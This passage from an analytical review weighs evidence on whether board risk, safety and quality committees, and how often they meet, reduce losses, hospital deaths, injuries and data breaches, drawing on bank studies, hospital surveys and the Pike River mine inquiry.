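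Even honest chairs could not say whether having a committee made their banks safer, and they could not know about problems that never reached them. The interviews are useful for showing how an active committee gets information, but a chair's confidence in that information is weak evidence that it is complete.

### JPMorgan's trading loss

Directors can lack the information they need to oversee risk. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy run by its chief investment office in London. The bank already had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, and the London office had its own chief risk officer. According to Bank Director, chief executive Jamie Dimon told a Senate committee that the London office had misinformed senior management, which had then misinformed the risk committee. "It's a little unrealistic to expect the risk committee to capture something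 like this," he said.

The committee had three members: the president of the American Museum of Natural History, the chief executive of a manufacturing and technology company, and the president of a family investment company who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. In July the bank added a fourth, the recently retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG International. More expertise might have led to better questions, but an expert given the same misleading figures could easily have missed the problem too. An independent check on the London office's positions would have helped more.

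The case proves only that having a committee and a chief risk officer is not enough to prevent a large loss. Losses that committees prevent rarely make the news, so a few famous failures can't show how well committees work in general. Robert Burns, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Bank Director that directors' ability to oversee management mattered more than whether a bank had a committee with a particular name.

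### How far this applies to safety

Banks, unlike dangerous industries, earn money by taking risk. *Governance, Risk Management, and Risktaking in Banks* (Stulz) defines good risks as those a bank can expect to profit from, and bad risks as those that offer no such reward. A well-run bank removes bad risks where that is worth the cost, but does not treat reducing its total risk as a goal in itself. A refinery gains nothing from gas leaks, so a safety committee that works should make them less common, and finding no change would be a clearer sign of failure there than at a bank.

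The contrast is less sharp when safety costs money. Postponing a shutdown to replace seized relief valves saves money this year, so the company could consider it a good risk even though an explosion would hurt workers and neighbours. A committee that considers only shareholders' returns might understand the danger and still approve the delay. A safety committee therefore needs a mandate to protect people as well as to keep the company's risks profitable.

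The measures of risk also call for caution, because share prices respond to what investors know, and a hidden hazard may not affect them until the accident. Both studies' data end in 2018, and the years after the law include no crisis comparable to 2008. A committee that mainly helps prevent rare disasters could have been useful without affecting volatility in calm years. Counts of refinery explosions could miss this kind of benefit for the same reason.

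Bank examiners also visit these companies regularly, read their committees' minutes and press for changes, so a new committee may have added little to already intense oversight. A committee might add more in an industry with few outside inspectors, although it would have less outside help in finding what managers had left out of their reports.

The studies provide very little evidence about meeting frequency, because every bank required to have a committee faced the same minimum of four meetings a year. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the number of meetings, along with whether the committee was separate from other committees and had an independent chair, to judge whether it met the legal standard. When they counted only committees that met all three conditions, they still found no effect on volatility or tail risk. They did not compare committees that met quarterly with those that met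 monthly.

Creating a risk committee that meets at least four times a year looks like a bigger change than going from four meetings to twelve. If the bigger change had no visible effect, a large effect from extra meetings alone would be surprising. But before the law, the full board or the audit committee usually reviewed risk at these banks, so at some of them the new committee may have done little more than take over an existing discussion.

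## Meeting frequency and company results

Most studies of meeting frequency count the meetings that companies report and test whether the number is related to company results. Some find that companies do worse when their boards or risk committees meet more often, and others find that they do better. Nearly all of these studies measure financial results rather than safety. Companies also often meet more because something has already gone wrong, so frequent meetings can look harmful in these studies even when they help.

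### Boards meet more after bad news

Vafeas (1999), in *Board meeting frequency and firm performance*, studied 307 companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that companies whose boards met more often tended to be worth less. This was because boards met more after the share price had fallen, so the association is poor evidence that meetings lower a company's value.

Vafeas also found that operating performance improved after years with unusually many board meetings, especially at companies that had been doing badly and at those not involved in takeovers or similar deals. The extra meetings may have helped, but companies at a low point often recover anyway.

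*The Impact of Corporate Board Meetings on Corporate Performance in South Africa* (Ntim and Osei, 2011) found the opposite association. Among 169 listed companies from 2002 to 2007, those whose boards met more often performed better. This could also mislead, because a well-run company may perform well for other reasons and also have conscientious directors who like to meet often.

Vafeas's first result has a reverse causation problem. Companies in trouble hold more meetings, which makes the meetings appear to cause the trouble. An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose half the companies in a dangerous industry are calm. Their safety committees meet four times a year, and 2% of these companies have a serious incident in a given year. The other half are troubled, with old equipment and a backlog of repairs, and their committees meet eight times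 a year. If those committees met only four times, 10% of the troubled companies would have a serious incident, but the extra meetings reduce this to 8%.

| Type of company | Meetings a year | Incident rate if all met four times | Actual incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Troubled | 8 | 10% | 8% |

A researcher sees only the number of meetings and the actual incident rate. Companies that meet eight times have four times as many incidents as those that meet four times, a difference of 1.5 percentage points for each extra meeting. But each extra meeting actually lowered the rate by half a point, and the four extra meetings together cut incidents at the troubled companies by a fifth. A regulator who relied on the raw figures might tell troubled companies to meet less often, which would cause two more incidents a year for every hundred of them.

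Researchers usually deal with this by comparing equally troubled companies, which works only if they can measure trouble and some troubled companies meet just four times a year. In the example, all troubled companies meet eight times a year, so researchers can't compare them with troubled companies that meet less often. Following each company over time doesn't help either. When a calm company becomes troubled, its meetings rise from four to eight and its incident rate rises from 2% to 8%, so the meetings still look harmful.

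Looking at the following year's results can create the opposite error. Suppose troubled companies have a 10% incident rate however often they meet, and half of them return to the normal 2% within a year for unrelated reasons. The group's rate then falls to 6%, and the extra meetings appear to have reduced incidents. This may explain some of the recovery that Vafeas found, since it was strongest at companies that had been performing poorly.

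### Risk committee meetings at banks

Several studies of banks count the meetings of the risk committee itself. Afaneh (2023), in *Risk Governance*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, examined 241 American commercial banks from 2016 to 2019. Each extra committee meeting per year was associated with an increase in non-performing loans equal to about 0.013% of total loans. At the average bank, 0.57% of loans were non-performing, so eight extra meetings would be associated with an increase of nearly a fifth.

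That estimate is fragile. It is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the plausible range for each extra meeting runs from almost nothing to about 0.027%. The estimate was about a sixth as large and no longer significant under the generalised method of moments, which researchers often use to deal with reverse causation. Afaneh suggests that banks with more bad loans may schedule more meetings in response, or that active committees may feel confident enough to accept riskier lending.

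The same banks also looked slightly safer when measured by core capital, which absorbs losses. Each extra meeting was associated with about 0.07 percentage points more core capital, compared with an average of 12.8% of risk-weighted assets. This association also disappeared under the stricter technique. Meeting frequency had no clear relationship with profits in Afaneh's main analysis, or with a measure of how close the bank was to insolvency.

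More frequent board meetings were associated with lower risk at banks in sub-Saharan Africa. *How do Board and Ownership Characteristics affect Bank Risk-Taking?* covers 220 banks in 16 countries from 2007 to 2018, and counts meetings of the full board, not the risk committee. Doubling the number of meetings was associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. That is a large difference, since the average provision was 1.5% of loans. The link with non-performing loans was much weaker and was statistically significant only at a looser threshold.

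The study's main measure of risk, the Z-score, is harder to interpret. It compares a bank's capital and profits with how much its profits vary. Banks whose boards met more often had lower Z-scores, which the study treats as a sign of less risk. But researchers, including Afaneh, normally treat a higher Z-score as safer. On that reading, the banks with more meetings were closer to insolvency, even though they set aside less for bad loans.

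Abid, Gull and colleagues (2021) found a similar split in *Risk governance and bank risk-taking behavior*, a peer-reviewed article on 185 Asian banks from 2010 to 2017. According to Afaneh's summary, more risk committee meetings were associated with less credit and operational risk but more insolvency risk. Perhaps the meetings improved lending, while banks with weak finances also met more often. Abid and colleagues also found that risk committees and chief risk officers, taken together, mattered less at state-owned banks, where political aims can override commercial ones.

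Most of these studies examine whether frequent meetings go with more or less risk on average. *The Role of the Risk Committee in Mitigating Risk-Taking Behavior* (Putri, Rohman and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether they restrain banks that have a particular reason to take risks, using data on Indonesian banks from 2017 to 2023. Banks took more risk when a few owners held most of the shares, but this link was weaker where the risk committee met more often. Members' expertise weakened the link more than meeting frequency did, while their independence made no significant difference. Banks whose committees meet often may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the weaker link.

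Putri and colleagues also describe Bank Bukopin, an Indonesian bank that had a liquidity crisis in 2020 after lending heavily to unproductive sectors. An internal investigation found that the people approving large loans had disregarded the risk committee's recommendations. More frequent committee meetings would probably not have changed those lending decisions.

Other published results are just as mixed. According to Afaneh's literature review, Mashamba and Gani (2022) found that African banks whose risk committees met more often held safer assets, while Kweh and colleagues (2018) found that Malaysian banks with more committee meetings were less efficient. Qureshi and Lamarque (2022) found no significant link between meeting frequency and bad loans at large European banks. These results don't all contradict each other, because a bank can hold safer assets and still be less efficient. But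 they give a regulator little basis for choosing a number of meetings.

Some of the better-known research cannot separate the effect of meeting frequency from the effects of a bank's other risk controls. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on six features, including whether the risk committee met more often than average. Banks that entered the 2007–2008 crisis with higher scores had fewer bad loans and smaller losses on the worst trading days. Frequent meetings may have contributed, or the difference may have come entirely from the other five features, such as a more powerful chief risk officer.

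The evidence for insurers is more limited. Abid and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ames and others that links having a risk committee to better ratings of insurers' financial strength, but the finding they report doesn't cover how often the committees meet.

### What a count leaves out

Even without reverse causation, a large effect of meeting frequency would be hard to detect because most boards meet about equally often. *Vanishing Board Meetings* (Hahn, 2007) found that the boards of Britain's largest listed companies were settling on common frequencies, although no rule required it. In the African study, bank boards met five times a year on average, and most were within one or two meetings of that. Researchers using such data are mainly comparing four meetings a year with six. The two extra meetings shorten the average wait for the next meeting by only about 15 days, which may be too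 small a change to show up in a company's results. Predicting the effect of monthly meetings from the same data involves a good deal of guesswork.

Counting meetings also gives each one equal weight. A committee that holds eight one-hour calls spends less time on its work than one that holds four three-hour meetings, yet its count is twice as high. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* points out that comparisons between companies may also need to allow for how many directors are meeting. It describes the count as a good guide to changes within one company, because board size changes slowly.

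A yearly total of meetings doesn't show when they took place or what they were about. Eight safety committee meetings could be two each quarter, or four regular ones and four in the month after an explosion. Meeting twice a quarter might help prevent an accident, whereas most of the extra meetings after an explosion are a response to one. Researchers often have to work with the total. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* (2022) describes board meetings as a dark room for outsiders, and says that the few studies of them have relied on overall frequency.

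The published findings may also be unrepresentative of what researchers have tested. If twenty teams looked for an effect that didn't exist, about one would get a significant result by chance at the usual 5% level, and journal editors would probably be most interested in that one. In a thesis, Afaneh tested five features of risk committees against five outcomes, and 20 of the 25 combinations showed nothing significant in the main analysis. The thesis had room to report them all, but a short article might have concentrated on the five significant ones. Some null results do get published, including Qureshi and Lamarque's.

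### What directors do when they meet

Unlike meeting counts, minutes can show how directors use their meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. They coded 4,758 pages from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The boards met about 14 times a year on average.

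About two-thirds of the issues the boards discussed involved supervising the company, not running it. In committee meetings the share was 79%. These are shares of the items discussed, not of the time spent, and the researchers defined supervision broadly enough to include approving the minutes of the last meeting and choosing a chair for the current one. Strategy accounted for only 1% of issues.

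Boards asked for more information on 8% of issues on average, ranging from 1% at one company to 21% at another. With about six issues per meeting, the average is roughly one request every two meetings. Even if extra meetings produced requests at the same rate, eight more a year would add only about four requests. The difference between companies suggests that a board's habits matter at least as much as how often it meets. With the same number of meetings, the board that asked most often would make about twenty times as many requests as the one that asked least often.

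Two of the boards had to decide on expensive early retirement plans. At one company, the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the directors approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received detailed costs but also wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would recruit from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting answers. Frequent meetings shortened the second board's wait but would have made no difference to the first board, which had no further questions.

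In the version of their paper published in 2013, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach put open disagreement with the chief executive at 2.5%, lower than the 3.3% in the summary of their 2011 working paper. In the body of the working paper, 3.3% is the share of decisions on which the directors did not all vote the same way. Boards rejected proposals outright in 0.9% of cases and partly accepted them in another 1.5%.

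Votes understate how much directors object, because many arguments end before the vote. Two boards wanted large cuts to their chief executive's budget. One demanded a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures. The minutes record both discussions, but only the first counts as a disagreement.

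The directors sometimes intervened on unimportant subjects. One board spent parts of two meetings carefully reviewing which employees should get company cars, and then wrote a new policy. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach class this as a major initiative because the directors took an active part in deciding what to do. A safety committee could be active in the same sense while paying little attention to the most dangerous plant.

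Eleven companies in one small country are a narrow basis for generalising. The government appointed the directors and paid them a modest fee for each meeting, and the researchers expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, which the chairs of American banks' risk committees described as an important part of their work. The chief executive attended virtually every board and committee meeting, which may have made directors more polite than they would otherwise have been.

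One case from the study is especially relevant to safety. A chief executive was good at starting new projects but less successful at managing daily operations. The board regularly received operational indicators from him, but he stopped reporting them when they got bad enough. The directors took many months to agree among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job. Some of them told him so, and he found a position elsewhere. The company announced that he had accepted a new post and thanked him for his contribution.

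## Hospital deaths, workplace injuries and security breaches

Hospitals are better than banks for testing whether a board committee makes an organisation safer, because they count deaths, many of their boards have a quality committee, and there are enough hospitals to compare. In the best-known American studies, death rates are lower at hospitals whose boards have such a committee. But almost all of these studies look at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the committee came before the lower death rates. Some studies of data breaches follow companies for years, but their results vary with the method.

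### Death rates and quality committees

In 2006 The Governance Institute, an American membership organisation for hospital boards, surveyed hospital leaders about how their boards oversee quality. Joanna Jiang and Irene Fraser of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, worked with the institute to compare the 562 responses with death rates. According to AHRQ's *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*, 61% of chief executives said their board had a quality committee. For six common medical conditions, the death rate was 5.4% at hospitals with a committee and 6% at those without one.

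That is six fewer deaths for every thousand patients. If the committee were the cause, a hospital that treats 2,000 such patients a year would save 12 lives a year by having one. That is a large effect for so little of the directors' time, which is a reason to suspect that the two groups of hospitals also differ in other ways.

Jiang, Lockee and colleagues (2009), in *Board oversight of quality*, compared individual board practices at 490 hospitals using a process-of-care score, which measures how often patients receive the recommended treatment, and a mortality score adjusted for how ill the patients were. They relied on an earlier survey of chief executives, probably the same one, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The figures below come from a review of 19 studies by Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient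 safety*. A lower mortality score is better, and the differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

| Board practice | Process score, with and without | Mortality score, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Specific item on quality in board meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Strategic goals for quality | 82.8% and 80.3% | 6.6 and 7.9 |
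| Board involvement in setting the quality agenda | 83.2% and 80.9% | 6.4 and 7.7 |
| Quality measures in executives' appraisals | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Reports to the board on corrective actions | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |
| Education of directors on quality | 82.8% and 81.9% | 7.0 and 6.9 |

The mortality score was about 22% lower at hospitals with a quality committee, which is hard to explain by better treatment alone. Suppose the process score is the share of patients who get the right care. The share who miss out is then 19.8% without a committee and 16.2% with one. Even if the right care prevented every death among the patients who got it, deaths would be only 18% lower with a committee. This calculation is rough because the two scores don't cover exactly the same care, but much of the gap in deaths probably comes from something the process score doesn't measure. The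 committee could have prompted other work, or hospitals with committees could have had more nurses or more money.

Boards with a committee were also more likely to use almost every other oversight practice. In the 2006 survey, 91% of them tracked quality on a dashboard (a page of key indicators), compared with 79% of boards without one, and 90% set strategic goals for quality, compared with 68%. A hospital might therefore get the same results from the dashboard and the goals without the committee. The committee's membership may matter too, because hospitals did better still if the chief medical officer sat on it, according to AHRQ's *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality*.

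Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between how well hospitals did and whether managers told the board how they had dealt with the causes of adverse events, which are injuries that result from medical care. The mortality score was slightly worse where boards got these reports. Hospitals with more adverse events have more to report, which could hide a benefit. In the 2006 survey, 83% of chief executives said their boards followed up corrective actions, so there were few hospitals to compare them with.

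The survey recorded whether a board had a committee but not when it created one. As with the banks that chose to have a risk committee, the comparison could therefore make committees look better or worse than they are. Studies across the field share this weakness. Of the 19 that Parand and colleagues reviewed, 18 looked at a single point in time, only five used objective measures of care or its results, and only one reported proper controls for other differences between hospitals.

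One advantage of measuring deaths is that a hospital can't easily leave them out of its records. The adjustment for how ill patients are is easier to influence. If a board starts asking about mortality, doctors may record their patients' other illnesses more thoroughly. The patients then look sicker on paper, and the adjusted death rate falls even though no fewer patients have died.

### Time on the agenda

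Several studies examined how much attention boards gave to quality. In *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010), Jha and Epstein surveyed more than 700 board chairs and compared hospitals that scored well on 19 measures of care with those that scored badly. Boards of high-scoring hospitals were more likely to have a quality subcommittee, to discuss quality at every meeting and to spend at least 20% of their time on it. Fewer than half of all chairs ranked quality among their board's top two priorities.

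Vaughn and colleagues found a similar pattern at 413 hospitals in 2006, according to Parand and colleagues. Hospitals whose boards spent more than a quarter of their time on quality did better on an index of illness, deaths and complications, but 72% of boards spent a quarter or less.

Boards may spend little time on quality because they believe there is no problem. *Effective Board Governance of Health System Quality* (Daley Ullem, Gandhi and colleagues, 2018) reports that low-performing hospitals often rated their own quality higher than it was, and were less likely to review their quality dashboards regularly. Such a board needs better information before it will see a reason to discuss quality for longer.

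Parand and colleagues list no findings that compare death rates by the number of committee meetings. The closest result, which had the largest gaps in the table above, concerns whether board meetings have a specific agenda item on quality. A board could add that item without holding extra meetings.

One result concerns how often boards review performance. *Implementation of hospital governing boards*, a study of Ethiopian hospitals, found that hospitals meeting more of the national management standards had boards that reviewed performance in several areas at least quarterly. Patients' ratings of their care were significantly linked to boards reviewing complaints, but not to quarterly reviews. Neither outcome measures harm, and a board that checks compliance with management standards every quarter will probably get more compliance whether or not patients are safer.

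The requirements a board sets may matter more than how often it reviews quality. *Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (2012) used a 2007 survey of 445 American hospitals, in which regular review of quality was the most common of 13 board practices. The practices it newly linked to better care or lower mortality included requiring major new clinical programmes to meet quality criteria, setting some goals at the theoretical ideal, and publishing the hospital's safety results. Each of these commits the hospital to something, which a review may not do.

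### Twenty-seven practices out of ninety-five

The Governance Institute later tested a much longer list of 95 board practices. Stepnick (2014), in *Making a Difference in the Boardroom*, reports that 27 of them were more common at top-scoring hospitals than at bottom-scoring ones. The scores came from a federal programme that adjusts hospital payments according to performance. The institute used the programme's scores for process of care and clinical outcomes (deaths within 30 days from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia), as well as its total score.

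Testing 95 practices against one outcome at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five links by chance alone. The institute used a looser 10% level, so it should expect nine or ten false links per outcome, or about 28 across the three outcomes. Half of these would be in the favourable direction.

The institute found 40 favourable links, spread over its 27 practices, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them. But other factors can also create false links. When the institute tested a fourth score, based on patients' ratings of their experience, 24 practices had significant links, 16 of them with worse ratings. Luck would produce about five unfavourable links. The institute didn't believe that good governance was making patients unhappy, and it set the results aside as inconclusive. That is sensible, but whatever produced those 16 misleading links could also have produced misleading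 links with death rates. For instance, large city hospitals might have both more formal policies and less satisfied patients.

The list gives reason to doubt that the practices themselves reduced deaths. Ten were linked to better clinical outcomes, as measured by deaths. Six of these concerned audits or executive pay, such as taking independent advice before approving executives' salaries, and another was a written policy on the board's role in fundraising. A fundraising policy is unlikely to prevent deaths. More likely, hospitals that are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. Only one of the ten dealt directly with the quality of care: a willingness to challenge the medical staff's recommendations on which doctors to appoint. Among top hospitals, 96.9% reported it, compared with 88% of bottom ones. The 27 practices on the list did not include a quality committee or a minimum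 number of meetings.

Real effects should also recur in new data. A 2012 analysis by the institute had found 14 practices linked to process of care, 13 of which remained in the later survey. Only two of those 13 were among the 27, whereas a random selection of 27 practices would be expected to include about four. Stepnick points out that the scores and the survey had changed, and that the boards probably had too. Even so, a hospital that had reorganised its board around the 2012 list would have found little support for doing so two years later.

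The same caution applies less strongly to Jiang and colleagues' results, because they tested far fewer practices and found that six were linked to both process of care and mortality. Differences between the hospitals are therefore a more likely explanation for the quality committee result than luck.

### From the boardroom to the ward

Directors don't treat patients, so a board can reduce deaths only through managers and staff. In *Hospital board and management practices are strongly related to hospital performance*, Tsai, Jha and Gawande (2015) used surveys of hospitals in the United States and England to study both boards and managers. Boards of high-performing hospitals paid more attention to quality and used quality measures to judge managers. Managers at those hospitals set quality targets more consistently and concentrated more on operations.

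As Daley Ullem and colleagues describe the study, hospitals whose boards paid more attention to quality also tended to have managers who monitored it more closely. Where boards tied executives' pay to quality, managers were stronger on targets and operations. Boards may have influenced managers, or a good chief executive could equally have improved the management and persuaded the board to take an interest.

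English researchers looked for a similar chain and found only part of it. *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?* used a survey of 334 board members from 95 hospital organisations in the National Health Service. The members rated their boards on 65 statements about, for example, how well directors understood the organisation and how they analysed complex problems. The researchers compared these ratings with a national staff survey and routine data on safety and quality.

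Where boards rated themselves more competent, staff had a better opinion of how their organisation handled errors, near misses and incidents. But the links with safety and quality outcomes were mostly inconsistent and not significant. Lack of time does not obviously explain this, since only 21% of the boards reported spending less than 30% of their time on safety and quality.

The staff result still matters because a board can't act on errors that nobody reports. If competent boards make nurses more willing to report errors, directors should hear about more of them. Here too, the effect could run the other way, since directors may rate themselves highly because people in their hospital already speak openly. The study also relied on directors' opinions of their own boards, and a board that hears little bad news could rate itself highly.

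Interviews and direct observation suggest where board oversight may fail to affect care. Parand and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Levey and others, who interviewed 96 leaders at 18 American hospitals. Board members without medical training felt they had a passive role in decisions on quality. In Australia, Braithwaite and colleagues observed clinicians who worked as managers and held discussions with 64 of them. The managers talked mostly about staffing, beds and equipment, and least about quality. A board committee could ask good questions every month and still have little effect if the people who run the wards seldom discuss the answers.

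Studies that observe boards directly usually cover only a few hospitals. Freeman, Mannion and colleagues studied four English hospital boards in *Decentring patient safety governance*, and Lee, Baeza and Fulop (2017) studied two in *The use of patient feedback by hospital boards of directors*. Research on this scale can explain how directors use what they hear, but it can't show whether their hospitals have fewer deaths as a result.

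Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers on hospital boards and safety. They found clear differences between high- and low-performing hospitals. Better performance was associated with committed leadership, measurable goals and well-informed directors. But much of the research consisted of one-off American surveys, and the reviewers called the field "relatively inchoate".

### When better oversight makes the figures worse

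Workplace injuries are harder to use as a measure than deaths, because the count depends on whether people report them. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year and staff report half of them. The board sets up a safety committee, which persuades managers to stop punishing people who report injuries. The number of injuries falls to 90, but staff now report 70% of them, so the recorded total rises from 50 to 63. A researcher relying on the recorded total would conclude that the committee had increased injuries by about a quarter, when it had reduced them by a tenth.

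Researchers can just as easily mistake a fall in recorded injuries for an improvement in safety. If the committee links bonuses to the injury rate, managers may discourage reports, and the recorded total can fall while people get hurt as often as before. Small chemical spills can be underreported in the same way. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, amputations or spills that reach a public river, but a single company has few of these in a year.

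Parand and colleagues consider the evidence clear that managers affect workplace safety outside healthcare. That supports only part of the case for a board committee, because managers see the workplace every day and directors don't. More reports are useful to a committee if they lead to repairs and other changes. Their review also includes a study in which 162 nurse managers at 16 American academic medical centres described changes they had made after reading incident reports. About 59% of the changes were to policies and practices, and only 8% were purchases of equipment and supplies.

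### Technology committees and data breaches

Data breaches don't injure anyone directly, but researchers have studied them over longer periods than hospital deaths, and the results show that a count of reports can be very misleading. Some boards have a technology committee, which oversees the company's information technology and often its security. In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) studied breaches reported from 2005 to 2014 and found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach.

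New committees and attacks from outside the company accounted for most of this. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to have a breach. This may be because committees take a few years to become effective. A new committee may also uncover breaches nobody had noticed, or the board may have created it because the company was already under attack. Any of these would produce more reported breaches at first and fewer later.

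Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found more reported breaches at companies with technology committees, and concluded that these companies are more likely to detect and report them. The evidence is thin, because only about five of the 127 breaches in their main comparison happened at companies with a committee. They also found more breaches where the chief executive had expertise in information technology, which they interpreted as better detection, and fewer where the finance chief did, which they interpreted as better prevention. That may be right, but their data contain only breaches that companies found and disclosed, so they can't distinguish detection from prevention. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, however, links chief executives with this expertise to fewer breaches.

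*Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) supports the detection theory more directly. It measured how long companies took to discover a breach and found that those with technology committees did so faster. Faster discovery would be a benefit even if the number of breaches stayed the same, because the thieves would have less time. But these are early results, and Xu and colleagues had yet to address the possibility that more vigilant companies are also more likely to have a committee.

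There is also evidence that oversight increases after a security breach. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research in which companies that had been breached were more likely to include information technology oversight in their audit committee's charter. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that boards increased their oversight of risk after an attack.

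Kamiya and colleagues found that companies with a board risk committee were less likely to suffer a successful cyberattack, after accounting for industry, size and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, the comparison is misleading. Attacked companies were more likely than others to have a risk committee, but financial companies largely explain this difference. Outside finance, 3% of attacked companies and 2% of the rest had one, a gap that could easily be chance.

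The data include only attacks that exposed personal information, which most American states require companies to disclose. This reduces the reporting problem, but a company still has to notice an attack before it can disclose it. The measure of risk committees is also crude. It counted only committees with "risk" in their name, so it missed companies such as eBay, where the audit committee oversaw risk. Careful companies may also have both a risk committee and better defences.

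The largest of these studies, Frank's doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 breaches. In a simple comparison, most of the arrangements Frank examined were associated with more breaches, which she attributes to companies strengthening oversight after an incident. But when she controlled for lasting differences between companies, having a cybersecurity committee was associated with significantly fewer breaches.

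That is encouraging, but the companies may have been returning to normal, as Vafeas's struggling companies may have done. Breaches are rare, at about 1.5 per 100 company-years, so a company that creates a committee right after a breach will usually go the next few years without another, whether or not the committee helps. A better test would take companies that had similar breaches at about the same time and compare those that then created a committee with those that didn't.

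These studies mostly examine whether a committee exists and provide little evidence on how often it should meet. Price and Lankton (2017) examined the charters of technology committees at 23 very large American companies and found that most committees met more often than their charters required. Raising the required minimum at such companies might not add any meetings.

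## Inquiries into accidents in mining, oil and chemicals

An accident inquiry can often find out what directors were told, which researchers who count committees and meetings rarely do. This is especially true if the inquiry can demand documents and question directors. It can compare the board's papers with what people elsewhere in the company knew at the time, and work out where a warning stopped being passed on.

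An inquiry can't show how often committees fail. Suppose a hundred safety committees each receive one serious warning in a year. They deal properly with 95 and neglect five, one of which leads to an explosion. The inquiry will describe that one neglected warning, and nobody will write a report about the 95 that were handled properly. The inquiry may also find that the directors mostly read injury rates, but this proves little if directors at companies without accidents read the same thing. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the few reports that mattered from the many that didn't.

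### The safety committee at Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on the West Coast of New Zealand's South Island, and 29 men died. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) devoted a chapter of its report to how directors and executives had run the company. The mine was new and years behind its production schedule, and the company lacked revenue and had to look for more funding. Nobody on the board appears to have worked in the local underground coal industry.

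The board's health, safety and environment committee had two members: John Dow, the chairman, who had retired from metal mining, and Raymond Meyer, a professor. Its charter covered serious incidents, the management of safety risks and compliance with the law. The committee was supposed to meet twice a year, but its last meeting was 13 months before the explosion, and the company had scheduled none for 2011. In September 2010, when the committee had not met for almost a year, the company filed a statement with the stock exchange that mentioned the committee and described a strong safety culture.

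Dow explained the gap by saying that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety. The board did meet every month, sometimes at the mine, and each time it received an operations report. The health and safety section of this report consisted mainly of injury rates and time lost to accidents. Dow was comfortable with the information, but the Royal Commission thought it gave directors little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe. The company had no proper analysis of near misses to give them, and they appear to have received nothing to show that the gas monitoring and ventilation worked.

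The directors came closest to asking about this on 15 November, four days before the explosion, when they questioned Douglas White, the new general manager, about safety systems at his first board meeting. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, the mine manager told the board that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a major problem.

### What the directors did not read

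People at the mine had recorded much worse. Over five days in October 2010, methane exceeded 5% of the air six times, roughly the level at which it can explode. In June, a mine official had reported that air was recirculating dangerously underground. He blamed inadequate ventilation, supervision, engineering and maintenance, and said nobody was enforcing the safety rules. The board would have met about five times between that report and the explosion.

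Two outside reviews in 2010 also found serious problems. The company's insurers commissioned one from Hawcroft, which assesses risks at mines around the world. Hawcroft rated a methane explosion as "possible" and said that the company had not yet completed risk assessments on ventilation and on its new method of mining with high-pressure water. It also repeated its 2009 advice to assess the risks of the whole operation. The board knew about the review, but Dow had not read the report and nobody had briefed the directors on it.

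The other review began after a professional colleague told Dow in August 2009 of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow talked to David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, who suggested auditing the mine's compliance with the law. Dow referred him to management. Stewart visited eight times between February and April 2010 and found serious problems with safety-critical systems. Dow asked him in conversation how it had gone but never asked for his reports. The mine's health and safety manager did not see them either.

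Dow told the Royal Commission that such matters belonged to the managers at the mine. He considered them very competent, and they had plenty of chances to raise concerns with him, including at company dinners and barbecues. He compared the division between governance and management to the one between church and state. When asked whether the committee should have checked that somebody had dealt with the problems in the June report, he replied that "it's a management issue to follow up."

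This has some merit. A part-time chairman can't read every incident report, and a board that tries to run a mine will probably run it badly. Stewart had not expected his reports to go to Dow. The law also gave directors a reason not to get involved, because prosecutors could charge a director only if he had authorised the company's offence, acquiesced in it or otherwise taken part. The Royal Commission noted that this liability was less likely to apply at larger companies, where directors are remote from daily decisions.

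But the Royal Commission rejected the comparison with church and state because the board delegates authority to managers and must hold them to account for how they use it. It criticised Dow's general attitude that things were under control unless somebody told him otherwise. This criticism seems right, because a director can ask whether the ventilation has been repaired without giving orders to mine staff, and asking takes much less work than doing the repair.

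### Would more meetings have helped?

The safety committee didn't meet for 13 months, missing about two meetings. The board held about thirteen monthly meetings in that time, but they didn't make up for the committee's absence because the safety figures in the board's papers were mostly about a different kind of accident. This suggests that the frequency of meetings wasn't what mattered most.

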